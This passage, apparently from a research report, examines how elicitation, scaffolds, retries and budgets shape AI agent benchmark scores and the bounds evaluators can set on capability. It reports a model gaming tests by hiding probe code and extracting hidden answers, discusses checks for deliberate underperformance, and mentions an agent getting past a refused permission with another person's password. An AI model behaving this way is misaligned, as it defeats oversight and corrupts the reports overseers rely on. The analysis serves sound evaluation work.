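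Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found a similar pattern on desktop tasks, where they limited steps instead of tokens. At small total budgets, a single run did best. With 200 steps in total, four runs and a selector beat a single 100-step run by 4.25 points. With 1,000 steps in total, ten runs gained 6.38 points.

Neither study planted obstacles. For obstacle recovery, the choice between one long run and several fresh ones probably depends on what the agent learns along the way. An import agent that uses half a million tokens to discover that the first service has closed can use that knowledge for the rest of a long run, while each fresh run has to discover it again. But a fresh run also drops mistaken beliefs. If the agent has wrongly concluded that no other source exists, starting over may be the only way to get it to look for one.

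### When a deployer can start afresh

Whole-run best-of-n needs several runs from the same starting point. Many deployers can arrange this by copying a virtual machine, letting an agent work in each copy and keeping only the best result. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that this approach fails on a user's live desktop, where parallel runs can interfere with each other. Separate machines don't solve the problem if the runs share an email account, a cloud drive or a shopping cart. The team left out eight of OSWorld's original tasks because they require Google Drive credentials. Fresh attempts are hardest to arrange for tasks like these, which keep data on a shared online service.

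Some software can generate alternative actions without copying the environment. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at every turn. A second model picked one, and the software carried out only that action. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the best setting raised K2-Horizon-375B's score from 73.3 to 77.9 percent and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B's from 47.5 to 55.2 percent. The best-of-n runs generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the baseline runs.

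This method seems to help with obstacles in particular. A language model reviewed the transcripts from 36 harder tasks and found that Qwen retried without diagnosing the error in 44 percent of ordinary runs, compared with about 22 percent with selection. K2-Horizon's rate fell from 17 percent to about 6 percent. Bhandari and colleagues chose these tasks because K2-Horizon had failed at least one ordinary run on each, which probably makes its ordinary runs look worse than usual, but the choice didn't depend on Qwen's results.

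The selectors were stronger models than the agents they guided, so some of the improvement may come from the selectors' better judgement rather than from having more options. Selecting among actions also does not always help. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), choosing among five candidate tool calls changed the average score on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, from 48.7 percent to 47.3 percent with one version of the selector and to 52.5 percent with another. Careful selection also doesn't make an action reversible once the agent has taken it.

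Where neither copying nor undoing is possible, the first failure can change the odds for the next attempt. Besides locking an account, it may leave a database in a worse state or lead an administrator to close the route. Let *q* be the chance that a failed attempt ends access for good. The chance of success within *k* attempts is then

*p* × (1 − *r*^k) ÷ (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

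If an agent has a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in a test environment that resets after each failure. In a live system where each failure has a 20 percent chance of ending access, the same 10 percent single-attempt success rate gives only a 34 percent chance over ten attempts, and allowing more attempts can't raise it above 36 percent.

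A deployer that can't reset a task may still get fresh attempts if it has many interchangeable targets. A criminal willing to break into any one of a hundred similar companies can treat each as a new attempt, as long as the companies don't warn each other and don't all have the defence that stopped the first try. A company repairing one particular customer's account gets only as many tries as that account allows.

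## From a measured score to a bound on a determined deployer

A determined deployer can ignore the evaluator's protocol. They can rewrite the prompt, buy more tokens, copy the environment and let the agent start again. The figure that matters for them is the best success rate within their reach:

*B* = the largest S(model, protocol) over all protocols in *A*

The set *A* contains every combination of scaffold, tools, retries, budget and attempts that the deployer has the money, time and skill to set up. The scoring rule is the same for every combination because it has to measure the result the deployer wants, such as a correct import table.

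No evaluator can test everything in *A*. Suppose an evaluator tries three protocols on the import agent and measures success rates of 43, 51 and 58 percent. If the deployer could have used any of the three, *B* is at least 58 percent, apart from sampling error. It could be 60 or 95 percent, because an untested protocol might do better. The best result an evaluator finds is therefore a lower bound on *B*. An upper bound also has to hold for protocols that nobody has run, so it needs an argument as well as test results.

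The lower bound holds only if the tested protocols belong to *A*. A score obtained with oracle feedback isn't a lower bound for a deployer who can't check answers, and a score from ten fresh attempts isn't one for a deployer whose account locks after the first mistake.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, calls its results "a reasonable lower bound" because METR had put limited effort into elicitation. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffold development for each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models in the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. More than 80 percent of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged at about $144 an hour, so a deployer could have paid for ten such runs and still saved money. Longer single runs would probably have added little,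 since most models' performance levelled off far below their token limits. Better scaffolds and selection among several runs could have improved the results more.

### What a deployer can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to put such improvements on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after initial training: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, selection among solutions, and the generation of training data. They expressed the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the computing power used in initial training would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a scaffold raises a model's score from 40 to 50 percent, and a model trained with five times as much computing power would score 50 percent without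 the scaffold, the gain is fivefold.

Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the techniques improve different tasks, so a deployer can't multiply the gains together. Later work measured some combined effects directly. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot.

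A measured gain is more informative when we know what it cost. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small open model. In a single attempt of up to 20 rounds, it solved 58 percent of 36 puzzles from a security competition for high-school students.

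The attacker could use the budget in five ways: repeating the same attempt more times, allowing more rounds per attempt, rewriting the task prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successful runs, or letting the model redesign its scaffold. Rewriting the prompt worked best, raising the success rate by more than 40 percent of its starting value, to over 81 percent. It needed only one extra model call per attempt. A pass@k score from identical attempts can therefore understate what an attacker would achieve with even a simple strategy that adds little compute.

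Much of this gain is the difference between making several attempts and making one, so it depends on an environment that can be reset and a clear sign of success. Where the environment can't be reset, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on practice tasks. Wei and colleagues found that this preparation tends to use more computing power, which makes it less attractive on a small budget.

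Five passes of further training on just 33 successful runs improved the model on the test puzzles at every number of attempts. After ten passes, it did better on first attempts at the practice puzzles, but its answers varied less and it gained less from repeated attempts. A deployer with many tries would therefore prefer the five-pass model, though one with a single try might prefer the ten-pass model.

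The model was small and the puzzles were easy, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models. Wei and colleagues also excluded stronger models and human help to isolate what the agent could contribute by itself. A deployer with either could do better than these results suggest.

Researchers disagree about how much automatic scaffold tuning adds. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes security agents that revise their scaffold after each failure. They outperformed what the original scaffold achieved in 16 attempts, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the revisions raised the limit of what the agent could do. However, the original scaffold might have done better with more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared the same kind of tuning with repeated sampling and step-by-step refinement at equal budgets and found no clear advantage.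 Doubling the budget didn't change this, even with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that benefited most from tuning.

The two results may differ because of the feedback. In security tasks, a program can usually confirm success. The second paper attributes its result to the agent's self-generated feedback, which was too noisy to guide the search. If this explanation is right, a deployer with a reliable check can gain more from automatic tuning than one who relies on the agent's own judgement.

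Budgets can also be far larger than those evaluators normally use. AISI points to MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing software from scratch. On work that would have taken a human engineer weeks, one recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not.

Of the additions a deployer could make, human help has been measured the least. Tian and colleagues' hints produced large gains, which suggests that a person who knows what went wrong could help a lot. The other studies here did not plant obstacles, so the gains they report may be larger or smaller when an agent has to recover from one.

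Falling prices enlarge *A* even if the deployer's budget and methods stay the same, so a claim about what a deployer can afford should include a date. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that prices fall tenfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost $1,000 in a year. Part of the fall comes from newer models, so the price of running any one model probably falls more slowly.

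### Fifty failures in a row

Suppose an evaluator plants an obstacle in one task and the agent fails in all 50 independent runs. If the true chance of success per run is *p*, the chance of seeing 50 failures is (1 − *p*)^50. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

The evaluator can therefore rule out success rates above 5.8 percent per run with 95 percent confidence. But at that rate, a deployer who makes 100 attempts has about a 99.75 percent chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.942¹⁰⁰, or about 0.25 percent.

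This upper limit isn't a forecast of success, because the true chance may be zero. Fifty failures are consistent with both an impossible task and one that a patient deployer would almost certainly complete. After *n* failures, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*).

| Failures in a row | Upper limit for one attempt | For 10 attempts | For 100 attempts |
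|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% | 99.75% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a standard procedure of six runs per task. That is reasonable for estimating an average over many tasks, but the first row shows how little six failures establish about any single task. An evaluator needs more than 2,800 failures on a task to keep the limit for 100 attempts below 10 percent. AISI's cyber runs that reached 50 million tokens cost roughly $10 each on average, and at that price 2,800 runs would cost about $28,000 for one task.

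The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. If a network outage spoiled all 50 runs, the evaluator has in effect observed one failure. The calculation also assumes that the scorer recognised every success, including any reached by an unexpected route, and that the model was trying. The 100 attempts help only if the deployer can reset the environment and recognise a success.

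The 5.8 percent limit applies to a single task. If the evaluator instead runs 50 different tasks once each and sees no success, the limit applies to the average success rate over tasks of that kind. The agent might still succeed every time on one in twenty of them, which matters if a deployer can pick the task. Such uneven success is common. On tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

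Most importantly, the limit applies only to the protocol that produced the failures. Suppose the import agent failed 50 times because its prompt named only one data service. The deployer adds a line naming the second service, and the agent now succeeds in nine runs out of ten. The old limit was correct for the old prompt, but *p* has changed, and the 50 failures contain no information about its new value. More runs with the old prompt would only have tightened the limit on the old *p*. Similarly, Duke University's scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one ARC-AGI-3 game from zero to nearly perfect.

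### What can support an upper bound

In November 2025, METR tried to put an upper bound on how dangerous OpenAI's models could become within six months, including whether they might automate AI research or sustain themselves outside human control. It started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and checked whether a better protocol would have changed its conclusion.

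Each run could use up to 32 million tokens, the most METR had allowed, but gains were modest beyond 5 million. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold, although infrastructure problems prevented METR from running them on exactly the same tasks. A score that levels off under several protocols is better evidence of a limit than one that levels off under only one, because a single scaffold may be holding the model back.

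A plateau is still weak evidence of a ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) give a short proof in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. If each round of revision raises a quality score that has a maximum, the gains can't add up to more than the distance from the starting score to that maximum, so they must shrink towards zero. This happens under any fixed protocol, even if another protocol would have a higher maximum.

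Several protocols also provide less evidence if they resemble each other. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran two Claude models with three kinds of feedback, five times each, on 55 coding tasks. In every round, there was at least one task that none of the 30 combinations solved. They judge that their six configurations were about as diverse as two. Similarly, three scaffolds for the import agent could all level off at the same score because none can reach the second service. The protocols need to differ in whatever might limit the score, such as tools, information or memory.

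To test this, the paper proposes holding the model fixed and comparing four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that lets the agent run tests, one that also lets it search, and one that also lets it write new tools and keep them. If each addition let the agent solve tasks it had never solved before, the earlier plateaus were not the limits of what the model could do. The team has not run the experiment, so the paper's claim that rewriting the scaffold can keep extending what a fixed model can do remains a hypothesis.

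A second kind of evidence is failure even with hints. If the import agent is told that the first service has closed and given the address of the second, but still can't produce the table, finding the second service wasn't its only problem. A deployer would also have to improve how the agent carries out the work, which is often harder than adding a line to the prompt. The evaluator can strengthen the hints step by step, up to a full outline of the solution, and record the level of hint at which the agent first succeeds.

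Before relying on such failures, an evaluator has to check the hints themselves. Xu and Wu found that an error message with an unusable instruction made recovery much less likely, so a bad hint can cause a failure that seems to come from the agent. A deployer could also supply the missing skill through a tool, such as a ready-made program for querying the second service. The cause may still be a limit on the run, such as a tight token budget.

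Both arguments also fail if a model underperforms on purpose. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of this. The monitor it used for part of that work had caught 79 percent of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it could miss real cases. OpenAI also told METR that it had shared every elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and METR relied on that statement without independently verifying it.

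### Safety margins

Since some uncertainty always remains, an evaluator can add a safety margin, a stated gap between the measured ability and the level that would cause concern. METR tested how much different choices changed its estimate, then projected the estimate forward. It resampled its data many times to get a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models and used one near the top. It also moved the starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally before release.

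| Estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| Excluding seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min |
| Worst-case projection for April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |
| Upper bound used in the risk assessment | 20 h |

The 20-hour figure is almost four times the highest estimate for the model itself. METR judged that even agents with that horizon would be too unreliable for the dangers it was considering. It was more confident in this judgment because agents generally do worse in messy real settings than on its benchmarks. It therefore treats a benchmark result as a rough upper bound on real-world performance, although its earlier paper calls such results a lower bound. Both can be true, because better settings could raise the benchmark score and real work could still go worse than the benchmark. But the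 upper bound rests on experience with earlier agents, and a determined deployer can break a messy job into clean tasks with clear checks.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which AI developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for margins. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these margins must allow for under-elicitation, abilities that emerge after the assessment and people getting around safeguards. The Code also requires elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Developers set and justify their own risk levels, so the size of the margin is largely up to them.

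A sensible minimum for the margin between a measured score and a worrying one is the gain others have already achieved with known techniques. If an evaluator measures 30 percent and would worry at 50 percent, the margin is 20 points. Wei and colleagues gained about 23 points for less than $36, and the scores in one of Starace's scaffold comparisons differed by 14 to 28 points, depending on how broken attempts are counted. Neither result transfers directly to another model or test, but together they suggest that a 20-point margin is thin.

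A margin can also go out of date. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly schedule reassessment around training, such as when a training run ends. If a deployer rewrites the scaffold between assessments, the model hasn't changed, so a training-based schedule doesn't trigger a new test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code of Practice is stricter because it requires developers to repeat the assessment when a model's integration into AI systems changes substantially. But the developer has to know about the change, and a deployer who runs an open model privately has no reason to report it.

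### Forecasts from cheap runs

An evaluator who can't afford many runs with large token budgets can fit a curve to runs with smaller budgets and extrapolate. AISI is developing methods for this and considers it an open question whether the approach works. The evaluator still needs to check the forecast against at least some large-budget runs. Suppose runs of up to 5 million tokens predict a success rate of 60 percent at 50 million, but the evaluator runs a random sample of the tasks at 50 million tokens and gets 75 percent. If sampling error can't explain the difference, the method underestimates the success rate at large budgets by 15 points, and the evaluator should correct the method or widen the margin.

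The check is necessary because runs with small budgets may give no sign that an agent would succeed with a larger one. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack with less than 30 million tokens, so a curve fitted to full completions in runs of up to 10 million tokens would have predicted zero completions at every budget. Counting partial progress, such as how many of the 32 steps an agent completes, provides more data for the forecast, but the last steps may be the hardest.

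A forecast that passes the check at 50 million tokens is still untested at a billion. A forecasting method that works for one model may also fail for the next, since AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks. Every run in the check uses the evaluator's scaffold, so even an accurate forecast covers only the effect of using more tokens within that scaffold.

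### Scores that are too high

Searching hard for good settings can instead make the measured score too high. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, and every scaffold has a true 50 percent chance of success on each task. Scores will typically vary by about 7 points around 50 percent by luck alone, and the best of the 20 will average about 63 percent. The evaluator would report 63 percent as a lower bound on *B*, although no scaffold tested has a true success rate above 50 percent.

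As with tuned scaffolds, the remedy is a separate set of test tasks. METR picks a scaffold and fixes technical faults on a small development set, then runs the chosen version on a separate, larger test set. One experiment in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* uses one set to develop scaffolds, a second to choose among them and a third for the final score. Wei and colleagues instead picked each technique's best configuration by its score on the 36 test puzzles, so luck may account for part of their gain.

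Choosing the best setting separately for each task inflates the score even more, because it amounts to pass@k. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matches the best real agent's performance on each task. This horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used the calculation only to show that its tasks could still measure longer horizons. It doubts that anyone could build an agent that comes close to this with one attempt per task, since nobody knows in advance which agent will get lucky on which task.

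Agents can also raise their scores by exploiting the scorer. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

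| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A run with cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure assumes it couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes it could. If METR caught all the cheating, the figure for honest work under this protocol should lie between the first and last rows, which differ by more than a factor of twenty, apart from sampling error. Excluding these runs isn't neutral either, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

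With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had moved the horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, because METR had confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs. METR suspects that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so a deployer could get different behaviour from the same model. Deployers would rarely benefit from this kind of cheating, since real work seldom comes with a hidden answer to copy, but a model that finds such shortcuts may also be good at getting past real restrictions.

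METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement, and they don't show whether its earlier projection was accurate. The 11.3-hour estimate, made two months after the projection's end date, is below both 13 hours 25 minutes and the 20-hour bound, but its interval extends to 40 hours, and the other two estimates are far above both figures. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

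## How to report dependence on settings

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. One evaluator had used the benchmark's official agent loop and the other a custom one, and the official loop had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, the researchers still weren't sure which score to cite.

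The researchers also rated how fully twelve benchmark papers described their own settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Papers on eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while papers on four traditional benchmarks, in which a model only answers questions, averaged 0.66. The agent papers left out more, even though agent scores depend on more settings. This was a small pilot, and the researchers don't know how high a realistic score could be.

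### One scaffold, the best scaffold or a grid

An evaluator comparing models can run them all in one scaffold, give each model the scaffold that suits it best, or test every model in several scaffolds.

Ye and colleagues used a single scaffold for Claw-Eval, their benchmark of workflow tasks. The scaffold has no prompt, code path or retry rule written for a particular model, and anyone can check this in the published source code. They did not use commercial coding agents because these differ in their tools and retry rules and change with every release. A score from such a product partly measures the company's engineering, and nobody can reproduce it after an update.

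They also checked whether their scaffold favours Anthropic's models, because it borrows features from Claude Code and similar products. The scaffold rejected 3.3 percent of all tool calls as malformed. Four models from other companies had lower rejection rates than Claude Opus 4.6, and no company's models led on every measure. This is fair evidence against a bias towards Claude, but other models may still be at a disadvantage. Six of the 14 models had rejection rates of 2.1 percent or less, so some of the other eight must have had rates above 3.3 percent.

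In the worst case, a model can hardly use the shared scaffold. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) used the open scaffold OpenClaw to allow switching between model providers. In a pilot, GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use OpenClaw effectively, so the paper replaced that model with Claude Opus 4.8. If it had published a ranking of both models, readers would have blamed GPT-5.3 Codex for a problem that came partly from the scaffold.

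The same setting can also help one model more than another. Ye and colleagues gave every model its highest reasoning setting. Going from low to high reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on the workflow tasks by 23.6 points, but GPT-5.4's by 3.7 points at most. GPT-5.4 led Gemini by about 4 points at the highest setting, but would have led by more than 20 if both had used low reasoning.

Testing models with a single scaffold works for comparing them under equal conditions, though the ranking may hold only under those conditions. The results are a poor guide to what a determined deployer could achieve, and they predict an ordinary user's results only if that user has a similar scaffold.

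Giving each model its best scaffold brings the score closer to what a deployer could reach. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard on which six leading models scored between 41.0 and 45.9 percent in the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and it reached 55.4 percent in Claude Code. The 55.4 percent score is more relevant to a company about to buy a coding agent, and a determined deployer could presumably do at least as well.

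When reporting each model's score with its best scaffold, the evaluator has to search equally hard for every model's scaffold, or the ranking will partly reflect differences in search effort. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also warns against running a competitor's model in a product such as Claude Code or Codex. Companies tune these products for their own models, so the result mostly shows how well the other model works with software built for a rival. A best-scaffold score measures the model and scaffold together. For ordinary users, the evaluator should test the scaffold they have, which may not be the best one.

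### What a grid adds

In a grid, the evaluator runs every model in every scaffold, so readers can see how the models rank under equal conditions and the best result for each. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* includes a small grid with three models, three scaffolds and two runs on each of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal scaffold had no retries and passed on raw error messages. The improved scaffold shortened the record, retried failed tool calls and returned structured errors. The full scaffold also checked each step and could return to an earlier saved state when something went wrong. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

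| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model came first in one column. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The researchers don't claim that this ratio is universal. Their choice of models and scaffolds made a large ratio likely, because the three models were within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard, while the researchers had built the scaffolds to differ.

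The changes in ranking are also less certain than they look. Comparing three pairs of models across three pairs of scaffolds gives nine chances for two models to swap places, and they did so in six. Three of those six swaps depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 runs. Each cell of the grid needs enough runs to tell a real swap from noise.

Grids can be cheap when the runs are short. The paper reports that its final runs cost $216, with a limit of 50 steps per run. A grid of this size, with 1,800 runs, would cost $18,000 if longer runs cost $10 each. The smallest grid that the paper accepts as valid has two models and two scaffolds, with everything else the same.

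Budgets add a third dimension, but they don't necessarily require more runs. If the agent doesn't adjust its behaviour to the cap, one long run also gives the score at every smaller budget. A greater difficulty is counting tokens the same way for every scaffold. *ClinLens* (2026) compared seven scaffolds on 126 tasks with clinical data. Three made some model calls that were missing from the saved logs, so their recorded token use is too low. Claude Code's turns also couldn't be matched to the attempts that the other scaffolds counted. An evaluator can avoid the undercounting by measuring token use at the connection to the model's provider, which every call passes through.

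### More tasks or more scaffolds

An evaluator with a fixed sum to spend has to decide whether to buy more tasks, more scaffolds or a wider range of benchmarks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out which of these makes a ranking more trustworthy. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores by source. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, their measure is

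reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *T* ÷ *t* + *S* ÷ *s* + *R* ÷ (*t* × *s*))

Here *M* is the variance between models after averaging over tasks and scaffolds. *T* is the variance that arises because models differ in which tasks they suit, *S* is the equivalent for scaffolds, and *R* is the remaining variance. The evaluator chooses the number of tasks, *t*, and the number of scaffolds, *s*. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models, and 0 means that it reflects none.

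Suppose *M* = 1, *T* = 4, *S* = 1 and *R* = 3.3. These numbers are invented.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.74 |

With one scaffold, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability only to 0.50, because adding tasks doesn't reduce *S*. More tasks give a more precise measurement of the model and scaffold combined, but they can't separate the effects of the two. The formula leaves out any effect that raises all models' scores equally, such as a scaffold that adds ten points to each, because it doesn't change the ranking.

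Hardy and colleagues fitted this kind of statistical model to almost 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. The leaderboard can therefore rank complete agents reliably and still be a poor guide for someone choosing a model to build on.

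Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test that already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

They also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models. Agreement was 0.85 (95 percent interval 0.63 to 0.95) on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 (almost zero to 0.58) on Online-Mind2Web. The intervals are wide because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the low figure is a reason to test more scaffolds rather than proof that the ranking is arbitrary.

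Hardy and colleagues could not determine whether models or scaffolds matter more overall. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis of the same leaderboard suggests that scaffolds matter more, but this result seems to depend on the method. Hardy and colleagues did find an 84 percent probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they help to solve. Two scaffolds with the same average score may therefore succeed on different tasks. In an obstacle test, one might do well on temporary faults and the other on closed routes, which is a reason to report results by type of obstacle.

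The largest projected improvement comes from spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of putting them all into one. This raises the reliability of a ranking across different kinds of agent work from about 0.44 to 0.75, without additional scaffolds. Reliability rises because a model that happens to suit one benchmark loses that advantage when the evaluator averages over nine.

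Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the whole leaderboard, and would still give a projected reliability of 0.71. These are projections from a fitted model, but four other agent benchmarks provide some outside support. Hardy and colleagues' adjusted ranking agreed with them better than a simple average of scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46, though three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models.

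*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, however, argues that adding benchmarks doesn't help, because each one comes with its own undisclosed scaffold and the effects of those scaffolds don't average out to zero. The two positions can be reconciled if scaffolds are disclosed and shared across benchmarks. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the scaffold behind every run is known, and one scaffold appears on eight of the nine benchmarks, so a statistical model can partly separate its effect from that of the AI models. Without that disclosure and overlap, pooling the benchmarks could leave the two effects mixed together.

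Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking of models is reliable. Hardy and colleagues found that, on every benchmark, absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings. This matters when a company or regulator compares a score with a danger threshold, because the decision depends on the score rather than the model's rank.

### Disclosure or a common standard

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, published in May 2026, argues that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the evaluator discloses the scaffold. It proposes a "harness card" with seven headings: limits on the run, tools, handling of the record, control loop, logging, checks on the output, and permissions. For an obstacle test, the most useful entries are which errors the software retries automatically, how error messages appear to the model, and when the run stops.

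The paper also suggests reporting recovery as a curve of how many runs return to useful work within one, three, five and ten steps of a detected error. The curve would distinguish between two agents that both recover 80 percent of the time if one did so immediately and the other after ten steps. The researchers propose it for future tests and didn't collect it in their own grid.

Listing the settings isn't enough if the evaluator counts every finished task as a success. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting separately what the agent attempted, what it completed, what it completed within the rules, and what an outside check confirmed. An agent that gets around a refused permission by using someone else's password has completed the task, but few deployers would want that counted together with completing it by finding a second service.

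Zhu, Sun and colleagues think disclosure doesn't go far enough and want every model comparison to use a common standard. The standard would fix how the software presents the task, keeps the record, reads tool calls and resets the environment, but benchmark designers would still choose the tasks and tools. Zhu, Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a tool call with a stray comma. Strict software rejects the call, while lenient software repairs it and carries on, so the same output can fail in one test and succeed in another.

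They model their standard on the wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air constant to compare wings. To keep the standard from going stale, they would number its versions and not compare scores across them. Ye and colleagues already number the versions of their task set for this reason. Zhu, Sun and colleagues would also report the length of runs, the tokens used and the time taken alongside correctness, and call one model strictly better only if it does better on all of these measures.

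The disagreement is about whether a common scaffold can be neutral. Zhu, Sun and colleagues consider it sufficient to apply each choice identically to every model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts a common scaffold as one valid option but notes that any scaffold includes choices that suit some models better than others. The evidence supports this point. Qwen's performance fell far more than other models' when Goose lacked a file-reading tool, even though the same rule applied to all of them. A standard scaffold is valuable because it makes a comparison repeatable, but a second scaffold is needed to find out whether the result depends on the first.

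A model that scores zero in one scaffold can do very well in another, so failing a standard test doesn't imply that an agent is unlikely to succeed in practice. Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that it does, comparing the test to a written exam. However, they limit their proposal to comparing models, which is different from finding the best result a deployer can get.

Disclosure can also enable misuse. For example, a prompt that doubles an agent's success rate on a test of breaking into computers is useful to an attacker. The evaluator can instead publish how much the prompt raised the score, how long it took to write and what each run cost, and give the prompt itself only to a regulator or an outside auditor. Other researchers then can't repeat the test and have to trust the auditor, but they still learn how much the score depends on elicitation. Withholding general methods would achieve little,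 since the ones McFadyen and colleagues relied on (larger budgets, shortened records and repeated submissions) are simple and widely known.

### Budgets large enough to be informative

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish capability curves and to compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. They point out that both ends of the curve matter for misuse, because the score at a large budget indicates what a well-funded group could do and the score at a small budget indicates how many people could do it.

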